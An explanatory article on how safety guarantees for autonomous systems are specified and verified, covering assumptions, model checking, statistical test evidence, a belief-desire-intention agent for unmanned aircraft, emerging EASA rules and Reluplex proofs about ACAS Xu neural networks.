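# Guarantees of safe behaviour for autonomous systems: what regulators and users can demand and what verification can deliver

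## What a guarantee of safe behaviour is, and who asks for one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without continuous human control. Service robots, driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and software agents are all examples, but their degree of autonomy varies. A robot may plan its own path through a building, for instance, while a person still chooses the destination. Because nobody directs each step, regulators and users want some assurance beforehand about what the system will do. A guarantee of safe behaviour is such an assurance, stated with the assumptions behind it and the evidence for it. Engineers support these guarantees with mathematical proof, simulation, testing and monitoring, often in combination.

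Suppose the manager of a care home wants to buy a robot with an arm and asks the supplier to show that the robot will not hurt anyone. The request is fair, but nobody can check it as stated.

A promise that a robot "will not hurt anyone" can be read in several ways. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, guidance from the German accident insurers' organisation (DGUV) on robots that share a workspace with people, allows two readings of "hurt". A contact may count as too hard once pressure becomes painful, or only once it causes swelling or a small bruise, and a risk assessment of the particular job determines which limit applies. A robot could meet the looser limit and still break the stricter one. The meaning of "will not" depends on how the robot and the person work together. A DGUV information sheet lists four ways: the person guides the robot by hand, the robot makes a safety stop, the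 robot adjusts its speed to its distance from people, or the design limits the robot's power and force so that a collision stays within set values. Under the last of these, the robot may touch people, and an inspector measures forces. Under distance monitoring, the inspector measures speeds and gaps. "Anyone" might or might not include a visiting child or a technician working with the cover off.

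Engineers therefore replace the request with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Often the hard part is writing down what everybody takes for granted. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave patients doses hundreds of times too high in at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987. The machine should never deliver radiation that hospital staff have not activated. Somebody has to include that rule in the program, although a human operator would not need to be told it.

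Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an authority sets to ensure safe design and operation. Standards are documents, usually written by panels of experts, on how to show compliance. Certification is an independent body's formal finding that a system complies with the applicable rules; Fisher and colleagues point out that this is a legal assessment more than a scientific one. Verification means checking the system, or a model of it, against its specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the system are what people need in real use. If a care robot's specification requires it to stay two metres away from people, the robot might pass verification but fail validation because its job is to help residents out of their chairs. A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

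### Assumptions and operating conditions

Most specifications have the form "if A holds, the system ensures G", where A is a set of assumptions about the world and G is the guarantee.

Here is an example with invented figures. Assume that the care robot's sensors detect anyone who comes within 2 metres and take at most 0.1 seconds to do so. Assume also that people approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second, and that the robot travels at no more than 0.5 metres per second and stops within 0.4 seconds of the alert. The robot therefore stops within 0.5 seconds of a person coming within 2 metres. In that time the person covers at most 0.8 metres and the robot at most 0.25, so the gap shrinks by at most 1.05 metres. This means G holds: the robot stops before anyone reaches it, with at least 0.95 metres to spare. If someone runs at 4 metres per second, the gap can close by 2.25 metres in the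 same half second, which is more than the 2 metres available. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second.

The assumptions are the main thing to look for in any guarantee. Strong assumptions make a guarantee easier to prove, and a supplier who assumed an empty room could guarantee almost anything. A buyer or an inspector should therefore read the assumptions (A) before the guaranteed behaviour (G), and ask how often A fails and what the system does then. A runtime monitor, a program that checks behaviour against a specification while the system operates, can also check for broken assumptions.

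The form also lets engineers divide the work of verification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a June 2024 workshop of 30 specialists, describes a rover whose components each have assumptions and guarantees, so that engineers can verify each one with whichever technique suits it. One component's guarantee can serve as an assumption for the next. The workshop left open whether results from such different techniques can be combined into a single level of confidence.

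Many of the assumptions concern operating conditions, which are the stated places, weather, tasks and users for which a guarantee holds. Engineers call these the "operational design domain". According to the workshop report, most deployed autonomous systems work under significant constraints on their surroundings, the people they deal with, or both. A maintenance robot at a solar farm, for example, moves inside a fence and rarely meets anyone. DAISY, a robot-assisted system for sorting emergency patients by urgency, suggests diagnoses and leaves the final judgement to a clinician, and its developers have not yet evaluated it with real patients. The report's statement about most deployed systems is the judgement of experts who discussed eleven case studies, several of them research prototypes, and who did not count deployed systems. It agrees with an earlier paper, *Trustworthy Autonomous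 Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022), which states that a human operator keeps a significant share of control, and the legal responsibility, in most deployed systems.

The workshop report does not treat the constraints as a failing. They often make certification possible, but a good record within them is weak evidence of how safely a system will behave outside them.

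### Six kinds of claim

Guarantees differ in what they promise, and so in what would prove them wrong.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system never does X | The arm never moves while its cover is open | A single movement with the cover open |
| It does X with probability at least p | The robot brings a meal to the right room with probability at least 0.99 | An error rate clearly above 1% over many deliveries |
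| It reaches a safe state within t seconds after a fault | The robot stands still half a second after its camera fails | One camera failure with a slower stop |
| It decides correctly given what it believes | Software that believes a person is in the way chooses to brake | That belief, followed by another choice |
| It causes no more harm than a human doing the same job | A car injures no more people per kilometre than human drivers on the same roads | A higher injury rate over enough distance |
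| Its maker builds and monitors it by an audited process | An auditor confirms that the maker tests every update and investigates every incident | A missing test record or an ignored incident |

The claim about beliefs is the least familiar. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because doing so looks like the only way to avoid a crash. The two look the same from the roadside, but the faults lie in different places, if the second case is a fault at all, and an investigator has to know which occurred to put things right. Mousavi and colleagues call this side of trust "beneficiality", meaning whether the system's decisions serve the user's interests. They argue that it might come to matter more than reliability, because nobody wants a robot with harmful aims to work reliably.

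However, a belief-based guarantee does not cover perception. The workshop report mentions a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing. If it then brakes hard, its decision is correct given its beliefs, but the driver behind may still hit it. The camera and the software that interprets its images therefore need a separate guarantee, which will nearly always be probabilistic.

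An auditor can confirm claims about process with near certainty, but they concern the maker's conduct, and a careful maker can still produce a dangerous machine. The value of such claims depends on how well good process has predicted good behaviour in similar products.

### Checking every run of a small model

Testing is a poor way to show that a system never does something, because a test covers only the runs that somebody tried. Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a model to see whether a property holds. Engineers write the property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, with terms such as "always" and "eventually".

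Three states are enough to show the method. In *working*, the care robot's arm moves and nobody is near. In *alert*, a person has just come within reach and the arm is still moving. In *stopped*, the arm is still. The robot starts in *working*. At each step the model allows these moves:

- from *working* to *working* or *alert*
- from *alert* to *stopped*
- from *stopped* to *stopped* or *working*

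One requirement is that whenever the robot is in *alert*, it is in *stopped* at the next step. In temporal logic, with G for "always" and X for "at the next step", this is written G(*alert* → X *stopped*). The model checker goes through the moves, finds that the only one out of *alert* leads to *stopped*, and reports that the property holds on every run, including the infinitely long ones. This is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens.

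An unplugged robot also satisfies most safety properties. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic controller, which could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. Specifications therefore also need liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The natural one here is that the robot always gets back to work eventually, written G F *working*, where F means "eventually". This time the check fails, and the program prints a counterexample: *working*, *alert*, *stopped*, *stopped*, and so on for ever. In this run, a person walks up to the robot and never leaves. The property holds if the engineer adds the assumption that the robot never stays stopped for ever. The result again has the form "if A, then G", and the care home can judge whether A is true of its residents.

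If the camera sometimes loses sight of the person, the model also needs a move from *alert* straight back to *working*. The safety property then fails, and the sequence *working*, *alert*, *working* is a counterexample. If the camera fails in this way once in a hundred encounters, the engineer cannot guarantee that the property always holds, but can use probabilistic model checking to compute the probability that it does. The robot stops correctly with probability 0.99 at each encounter. Over a hundred independent encounters, which a robot in a busy corridor might have in a week, the probability that it stops correctly every time is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37.

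The method has two well-known limits. Its results are only as accurate as the model and the requirement it is given, and the three-state model of the care robot omits the real arm's speeds, loads and worn joints. Models also grow fast, with thirty yes-or-no variables already giving more than a billion combinations. One response is program model checking, which explores the software itself instead of a simplified description, but its checks are slower and more complicated. Theorem proving avoids listing states; a user constructs a proof that the system meets its requirements, and a proof assistant checks each step. Runtime monitoring works on the real machine in its real surroundings but detects a violation only when it occurs, so Fisher and colleagues consider it unsuitable where even one violation is unacceptable. They conclude that no single method is enough for certification.

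### What a clean test record supports

Claims of the form "with probability at least p" can draw on experience, and there is a simple formula for how much experience they need. Let p be the failure rate that the supplier wants to rule out, and run n independent trials under the same conditions. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, this must be 0.05 or less. Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

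n ≈ 3/p

To support the claim that the care robot drops fewer than one cup in a hundred, the supplier needs 299 handovers without a drop. To support a claim of fewer than one in a million, it needs about three million.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) explains that after a clean run, one must either believe that the tests happened to hit on a very rare event or give up the hypothesis that the system is too dangerous. The 95% means that an unsafe system would pass the test by luck at most 5% of the time, not that this particular robot has a 95% probability of being safe. If one cup falls, the supplier must count that failure and needs about 473 handovers in total to make the same claim.

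For rare catastrophes, the amount of testing needed soon becomes impractical. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a 2014 paper, puts the test flights before an airliner's certification at around a thousand, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. A thousand flights without failure support a failure rate below 3 in 1,000, which would still allow some 186,000 failures over 62 million flights. The paper argues that regulators don't have to predict the whole life of an aircraft type on the first day. They need enough confidence for, say, the first six months with a small fleet, and part of that confidence comes from the assurance work on the software. Six months without failure then count as evidence for the next six, with more aircraft. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the early passengers bear the risk while the evidence comes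 in. The approach therefore also needs somebody who watches the record and can halt the fleet.

Prior confidence also needs a basis, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests starting with how many of the earlier systems that passed similar verification turned out to have no safety faults. Even a long history cannot distinguish a perfect design from one whose only faults show up extremely rarely. Some risk also remains however good the software is, because a tyre can burst on a motorway.

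The formula's own assumptions also need checking. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. Its successive decisions concern nearly the same scene, so they are at best approximately independent. The trials also have to come from one narrow set of conditions, for instance dry daytime junctions at 10 to 15 metres per second with one version of the software. Failures are hard to count, too. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, they cannot tell a false alarm from a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse records can lead to dangerously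 optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### From human licences to machine requirements

Regulators cannot use these methods to decide which properties to demand, and existing rules are only a partial guide. According to Fisher and colleagues, current certification often assumes that a system has a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify all of them in advance, and that the set stays the same for as long as the system is in use. These assumptions may come close to holding for a machine in a closed factory, but they do not for a robot that learns new behaviour in a family's kitchen.

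Their proposal first sorts an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles quick responses to the surroundings, as an autopilot does when it holds a course. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the rules of the air, to normal situations. The principles layer handles situations that the rules do not cover, or in which following them would do harm. Pilots call the human equivalent airmanship. For example, if an unmanned aircraft is about to crash, it should cross a forbidden boundary into an unpopulated area and tell air traffic control, rather than obey the boundary and come down on a town.

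Not every machine needs all three layers. A robot vacuum cleaner has reactions and a few rules, and can switch itself off when something goes wrong. A home assistant that gives medical reminders will face real dilemmas, so it also needs principles. Fewer methods are available for checking that layer. Researchers have applied model checking to all three layers, including to simple ethical choices, but in 2020 Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposal for testing the principles layer.

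They suggest finding the requirements by looking at how society licenses people for the same work. An assessor would ask what the human licence tests, which abilities it assumes every human has, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified, and what the designers of the controls assumed about the operator. The answers do not carry over directly. A written exam works for a trainee pilot, who has to understand the material to answer, but software could store every rule without being able to apply one, so the assessor needs scenarios or proofs instead. The assumed abilities are harder to turn into requirements because they are not written down. For example, no regulation obliges a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, since any pilot would notice if one were missing.

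The approach looks strongest in aviation, where the licences are detailed. It offers less for the home, where nobody needs a licence to help a parent out of a chair. The same authors rate the decisions of home assistant robots as very complex, their potential for harm as medium, and the existing level of regulation as low.

### What regulators need and what users need

A regulator and a care home resident can both ask for a safe robot but need quite different things. If a dangerous fault occurs on average once in 10,000 hours of operation, a regulator responsible for 10,000 robots running at the same time should expect one every hour. A household that uses its robot for two hours a day would wait almost fourteen years on average. The household can therefore learn almost nothing about the fault rate from its own experience, while the regulator can estimate it if somebody collects the data.

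So the regulator needs evidence it can audit about the engineering as well as the behaviour. That evidence should show whether the maker tested enough, whether its models left out something important, and whether the verification tools are correct. The regulator also needs someone to hold accountable. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends that developers design for this from the start, so that an investigator can trace an action back to the component or process that caused it. It accepts that no system can be absolutely safe in an unpredictable environment, and concludes that the law has to settle beforehand who is responsible and who pays.

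While the arm is moving, a resident needs to be able to predict what the robot will do next and to stop it, and an audit file is of little use for either. Prediction matters partly for comfort and partly because safety in a shared task also depends on the person, who may reach across the arm if they expect it to wait. Stopping is fairly simple for a slow machine on wheels, although people can trip over a robot that halts in an unexpected place. For other machines, a stop needs as much design as any other behaviour. One of the workshop's case studies is a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS and the signal can fail. Cutting its motors would drop it onto whatever is below, so its developers built the safety work around an autonomous return, in which the drone retraces its path and lands after a failure.

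## An unmanned aircraft: checking the program that replaces the pilot

To certify a new airliner, a manufacturer has to show that the airframe, engines and flight software are safe. It does not have to show anything about the pilot, because the regulator licenses pilots separately and assumes a qualified crew will fly the aircraft. Once a program takes over the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer has to provide evidence about those decisions too. Under British guidance from 2010, unmanned aircraft were expected to be no less safe than manned ones, behave equivalently, and fit in with air traffic control and other airspace users, but regulators had not yet settled what would count as proof.

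In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues proposed treating the decision program as a substitute for the pilot. Pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, so the researchers checked whether the program's choices do too, beginning with three rules. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work to 23 requirements and connected the program to a flight simulator. Both studies leave the airframe and the automatic flight controls to established methods.

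### Beliefs, goals and plans

The program is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are the information it holds about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is acting on now. These terms are metaphors and are not meant to imply that the program has a mind. A belief, for example, is a database entry such as *altitude(1000)*.

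They chose this design because it shows the program's reasons for acting. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) point out in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that engineers ask what ordinary software does and when, but with an autonomous system they also need to know why. A neural network can act autonomously too, but its reasons are often opaque.

Programmers write the agent in Gwendolen, a language made for programming agents. They give it some initial beliefs and goals and a set of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of deeds. In one plan from the 2011 study, the trigger is that the agent acquires the goal of dealing with an approaching object. The condition is that the agent believes it is in normal flight and has some current direction. The deeds are to delete the belief that flight is normal, replace the current direction with "right", and then add two beliefs, that the aircraft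 is in emergency avoidance and that an object is approaching. The agent in that study had 44 plans.

In the 2014 study, the agent sits above a flight control system and polls seven subsystems in turn, including the collision sensor, the fuel gauge and the route planner. It decides when to taxi, which route to fly and when to break off and avoid another aircraft. The flight control system works out the movements, so the agent does not move the control surfaces itself. This division makes exhaustive checking possible because, although the physics of flight is continuous, the agent mostly works with yes-or-no facts, such as whether another aircraft has come within a set distance.

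### From a rule of the air to a formula

One of the three rules concerns two aircraft that approach each other roughly head-on, with a danger of collision. Each must alter its course to the right. To turn this into something a model checker can test, the researchers first narrowed "each" to their own aircraft, since they had no control over the other one. Next they replaced the situation with a belief, because a program cannot respond to an aircraft it has no information about. They did the same with the action: the agent sets its direction to "right". With G for "always", as before, and B for "the agent believes", the result is

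G(B *approaching* → B *right*)

At every moment, if the agent believes that an aircraft is approaching head-on, it also believes that its own direction is to the right.

The formula omits part of the rule, because the sensor now determines what counts as "roughly head-on" and as "danger". The formula is also weaker than it looks, because an agent that ignored the sensor's alert would satisfy it by never storing the belief *approaching*. Among the plans printed in the 2011 paper, only the one described above stores that belief, and it does so just after setting the direction to the right.

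The 2014 study writes the rule differently:

G(B *intruder* → F B *avoiding*)

If the agent believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to emergency avoidance. This requirement no longer includes the word "right", because the researchers assume that the route planner will choose a route to the right. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted after the collision would still comply. Webster and colleagues mention model checkers that can add a time limit, such as five seconds, but they did not use such a checker here.

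### Running every branch of the program

Agent Java PathFinder, the model checker in both studies, extends a tool NASA developed for Java programs. It is a program model checker, so it runs the agent's own code. Wherever more than one message could arrive next from outside, it follows one possibility, then goes back and follows the others. At every step it checks the agent's beliefs, goals and actions against the formula.

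A later paper by Dennis, also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives a small example. A robot has two plans: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. The two beliefs give four combinations. If the programmer gives the path-following plan priority, the robot drives on when it believes there is both a path and an obstacle, and the checker reports this. Dennis says wrong priorities between simultaneous events are typical of the errors the method finds.

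In the 2011 study, researchers planted an error of this kind. Near an aerodrome, aircraft must normally make all turns to the left, so the agent could receive a request to turn left just as another aircraft approached head-on. The correct program gives priority to avoiding the collision. When the researchers removed that priority, the agent began to turn right and then turned left. The checker found the violation.

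The researchers had also written a simpler version without beliefs or goals, which an ordinary model checker called SPIN could check in milliseconds per rule. Checking the agent program took minutes or hours, but that program could express more complicated judgement. Suppose the other aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. A competent pilot would also turn left, because turning right would bring the two together. Webster and colleagues added plans for this case, so the agent would sometimes break the original formula. They therefore divided the rule into three cases: turn right if the other aircraft intends to go right, left if it intends to go left, and right if its intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three.

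The researchers see no real conflict with the Rules of the Air, since human pilots have the same discretion. That seems right, but the researchers themselves decided where that discretion begins. A regulator would have to approve the rewritten rule as well as the proof.

### Twenty-three requirements and an unplanned bug

Eight of the 23 requirements in the 2014 study come from the Rules of the Air. The other fifteen come from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice that the written rules leave out.

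| Requirement | Origin | What the checker tested |
|---|---|---|
| Do not taxi without permission | Rules of the Air | Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |
| Stay 500 feet from other aircraft | Rules of the Air | After a 500-foot alert in flight, the agent eventually switches to avoidance |
| Watch for other aircraft | Airmanship | In flight, the agent never stops asking the collision sensor for news |
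| Check the fuel before taxiing | Airmanship | Whenever the agent orders a taxi route, it holds a belief about the fuel level |
| Avoid closed airspace | Airmanship | After a closure notice, the agent eventually orders a diversion |
| Stop once the mission is complete | Airmanship | After completion, the agent eventually drops the goal for good |

Nobody would write the last one down for a human pilot.

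Most requirements held on the first attempt, but some failed. Webster and colleagues describe one failure in detail, and give run times only for that requirement. The requirement was that the agent should eventually delete every fuel figure it stores, because with two figures in memory it might approve a route for which the aircraft has too little fuel. The checker found a violation after 28 states, in 5 minutes 41 seconds. The agent's list of beliefs at the violation showed the aircraft parked at Sumburgh airport at the end of its mission, with a fuel level of 200 litres still in memory. The programmers found that the agent received fuel updates at three points in a mission but deleted them at only two. They added the missing deletion and ran the check again, which covered 365 states in almost two hours and found no error.

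Simulated flights had not revealed the bug because the virtual aircraft always carried enough fuel. This was one bug in a research prototype, but nobody had planted it, and it appeared only under a combination of circumstances that a test team could easily miss.

### What flight simulation added

The check of the 500-foot rule in the table uses a yes-or-no alert that contains no distances, so it does not show that the aircraft stays 500 feet away. To check that, the researchers built a second model with positions, headings and speeds. In this model, the unmanned aircraft and another aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant altitude, and the other aircraft never changes course. The unmanned aircraft's sensor detects it from 20,000 feet away.

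In this model, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart. In the flight simulator, the same encounter brought them within 820 feet of each other. The main cause of the difference seemed to be that the model aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees per second. With that turn rate added, the model gave a separation of 929 feet. The researchers then had the checker repeat the encounter for every sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet), in one-metre steps. The separation never fell below 500 feet.

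The model still predicts 109 feet more room than the simulator does, so the remaining error is on the unsafe side. The margin is large enough to cover that error here, but it might not be with a slower turn or a shorter sensor range. Nobody compared either figure with a real flight. The physical model also contains only one kind of encounter, whereas the yes-or-no model covers the agent's response to an alert from any cause. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different amounts of physical detail.

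### The gap between belief and world

The 2014 study assumes that the sensors are always accurate. If the collision sensor misses a glider, the agent never forms the belief *intruder* and has no reason to turn, so the two aircraft may collide even though the formula remains true.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this. Their guarantee covers the system's decisions, not its overall effects. In its general form, it says that the agent never intends an action it believes will eventually lead to something bad. They leave the accuracy of those beliefs to other methods, partly because nobody can build a perfect model of the real world. In a 2011 technical report, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues took a step towards addressing accuracy by adding probabilities to the model.

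Runtime monitoring closes part of the gap. Checking every combination of beliefs takes a long time, so engineers often rule some out in advance. Dennis describes a cruise control agent for a car. With no assumptions about the driver, the check covered 4,906 states in 32 minutes. When the engineers assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, it covered 1,677 states in 8 minutes. A monitor then detects drivers who break those assumptions. In one test, the researchers removed the software's power to override the driver, so the guarantee depended on the driver's behaviour. The monitor correctly raised a warning when a simulated driver accelerated in an unsafe situation. However, such a monitor detects only patterns that the engineers excluded. A false report of clear sky would raise no alarm, because clear sky is a normal sensor reading.

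### The comparison with a human pilot

Fisher, Dennis and Webster reply that people judge one another in the same way, regarding a person as behaving safely if they take all the available information into account and competently make the safest decision they can. Aircraft certifiers demand even less and usually just assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, but when an agent replaces the pilot, an engineer can verify that assumption.

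This is a good argument for examining decisions separately, and the agent's decisions may even be easier to trust than a pilot's. An examiner can test a candidate pilot in a few dozen situations, while the model checker covers every combination of beliefs in its model. The program will also choose the same way next year unless somebody changes it.

Licensing a human pilot tests perception as well as decisions. Candidates must pass a medical examination that includes eyesight, and fly with an examiner who can see whether they notice other traffic. A pilot who hits another aircraft because they never looked out of the window is not excused. The airmanship requirements cover part of this duty to keep watch, since they oblige the agent to keep requesting data from its sensors, but they don't limit the time between requests or test whether the data are correct.

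Pilots can also doubt the information they are given. If the fuel gauge reads full after five hours in the air, a pilot will suspect the gauge. The agent can allow for a faulty gauge only if a programmer has given it a belief for "gauge faulty" and a plan that uses it. The comparison with human licensing therefore supports demanding more evidence than the proof provides. A regulator would also need to know how often the sensors miss another aircraft, or report one that isn't there, in the conditions where the aircraft will fly.

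### Reasons and liability

After an accident, an investigator who wants to know why a human pilot turned left has to rely on what the pilot remembers or said at the time. A BDI agent can store its beliefs, its goals and the plan it chose. These records helped the programmers investigate the fuel bug, because they could start from the list of beliefs at the moment of failure. Fisher, Dennis and Webster use the same records to distinguish an "innocent" agent with inaccurate beliefs from one that chose an action it believed to be dangerous.

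The difference matters for liability because different people have to explain each kind of fault. If the agent believed the sky was clear when it was not, whoever made or maintained the sensors and the software that interprets them has to explain the error. If its beliefs were true and it still chose a forbidden action, the manufacturer has to explain the plans and why verification missed the fault. The agent may also have followed a verified rule that was a bad rule, in which case the people who wrote and approved the rule have to justify it. The record does not determine who pays, and investigators also need the raw sensor data to check whether the agent's beliefs were true.

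### What aviation regulators ask for in 2025 and 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they set general standards for AI that helps a person or cooperates with one. The public could comment until March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation.

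The rules for a program that replaces the pilot would depend partly on how much is left to people. A 2026 EASA paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization sets out a scale from Level 0 to Level 3. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. At Level 1 it supports a person, at Level 2 it acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention at the time. Webster and colleagues assumed that a remote pilot could always take control, which would seem to put their agent at Level 2. Without that pilot it would belong at Level 3, which the November proposal does not cover.

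In June 2026 EASA released a draft concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, that extends its guidance to Level 3 and to symbolic AI, meaning systems that reason over explicitly stated knowledge. The paper is not binding and may not apply to a BDI agent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft, it separates symbolic AI, in which a reasoning engine draws its own inferences, from traditional programs, in which a person wrote every rule and can trace it. The agent in these studies has handwritten plans and an engine that selects among them, so it looks closer to a traditional program, but EASA would have to decide. If EASA classed it as traditional, the natural route would be DO-178C, the existing standard for airborne software, which has had a supplement on formal methods since 2011.

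No regulator appears to have approved an aircraft on evidence of this kind, at least up to 2020. Webster and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept on a virtual aircraft. They noted that the model checker would have to pass a rigorous qualification before the American or British authorities could accept its results. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues still treated certifying an unmanned aircraft for autonomous flight in civil airspace as an open problem.

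EASA was already applying its AI concept papers to certification projects before it had final rules, according to its 2023 roadmap. It did this through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that the normal rules do not cover. In October 2024 the agency's AI programme manager said that its framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). A Level 1 system assists a human pilot, so approving one would not show what evidence EASA would accept for a program that replaces the pilot.

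## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

The agent that flew the unmanned aircraft had a few dozen handwritten plans, and an engineer could read each one. Many autonomous systems also contain a neural network, a program that multiplies and adds its inputs using thousands or even billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the choice between explicit rules and learned components as a compromise, since rules are often easier to verify and learned components usually scale better.

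ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became a standard test case for verifying neural networks. It advises an aircraft to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* how to prove properties of these networks.

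### Inputs, outputs and weights

The system uses seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The last two inputs select which network to use. With nine time values and five possible pieces of previous advice, there are 45 networks. Each takes the other five inputs and produces five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

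Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. A unit multiplies each value from the layer before by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it unchanged and is called "active". Otherwise it outputs 0 and is called "inactive".

An inspector could look up the advice for any encounter in the original table. The network's weights can't be read this way, because each one affects the advice in a great many encounters and none stands for a condition such as "intruder on the left". Its 300 units can each be active or inactive, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations, each with its own formula for the scores. Earlier certification work on this family of systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a wrong answer could lie between any two tested points.

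### Proving a property by searching for a violation

One of the properties concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at well over 900 feet per second. In that situation, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. The Reluplex solver looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in this region that breaks the property. If it establishes that there is none, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

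A network with one input x and two units is enough to show the method. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the output y is the sum of what they produce:

a = max(0, x),  b = max(0, −x),  y = a + b

Suppose somebody claims that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The solver searches for a case where y is at least 0.5, and it allows the values to contradict one another for a while as it repairs them:

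1. All values start at 0. This makes y too small, so the solver sets it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals a + b, so the solver raises a to 0.5.
3. The first unit now outputs 0.5 while receiving 0, which is impossible. The solver raises what it receives to 0.5, and x must therefore be 0.5 too.
4. The second unit then receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as it should. All the equations hold, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample and the claim is false.

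The claim that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1 is true. To check it, the solver looks for a y above 1. Simple bounds can't rule this out, because a and b can each be as large as 1, and the bounds alone allow y to reach 2. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases.

- If the first unit is active, x is at least 0 and a = x. The second unit receives a number that is zero or negative, so b = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
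- If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0 and a = 0. The second unit receives −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case allows a y above 1, which proves the claim.

Once the solver has fixed every unit as active or inactive, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can decide whether they have a solution. Splitting on all 300 units would create far too many cases, but one split can settle several units, as it settled both in the example. Reluplex splits on a unit only after five attempts to repair it. In ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds fixed all the others. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

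### What the proofs found

The researchers tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45. The times below are totals for the networks on which the solver reached an answer.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
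| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1 network, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 50 hours |
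| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer on 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | Violated on 1 | 11 hours |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 28 hours |
| Distant intruder, on another network: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 5.5 hours |

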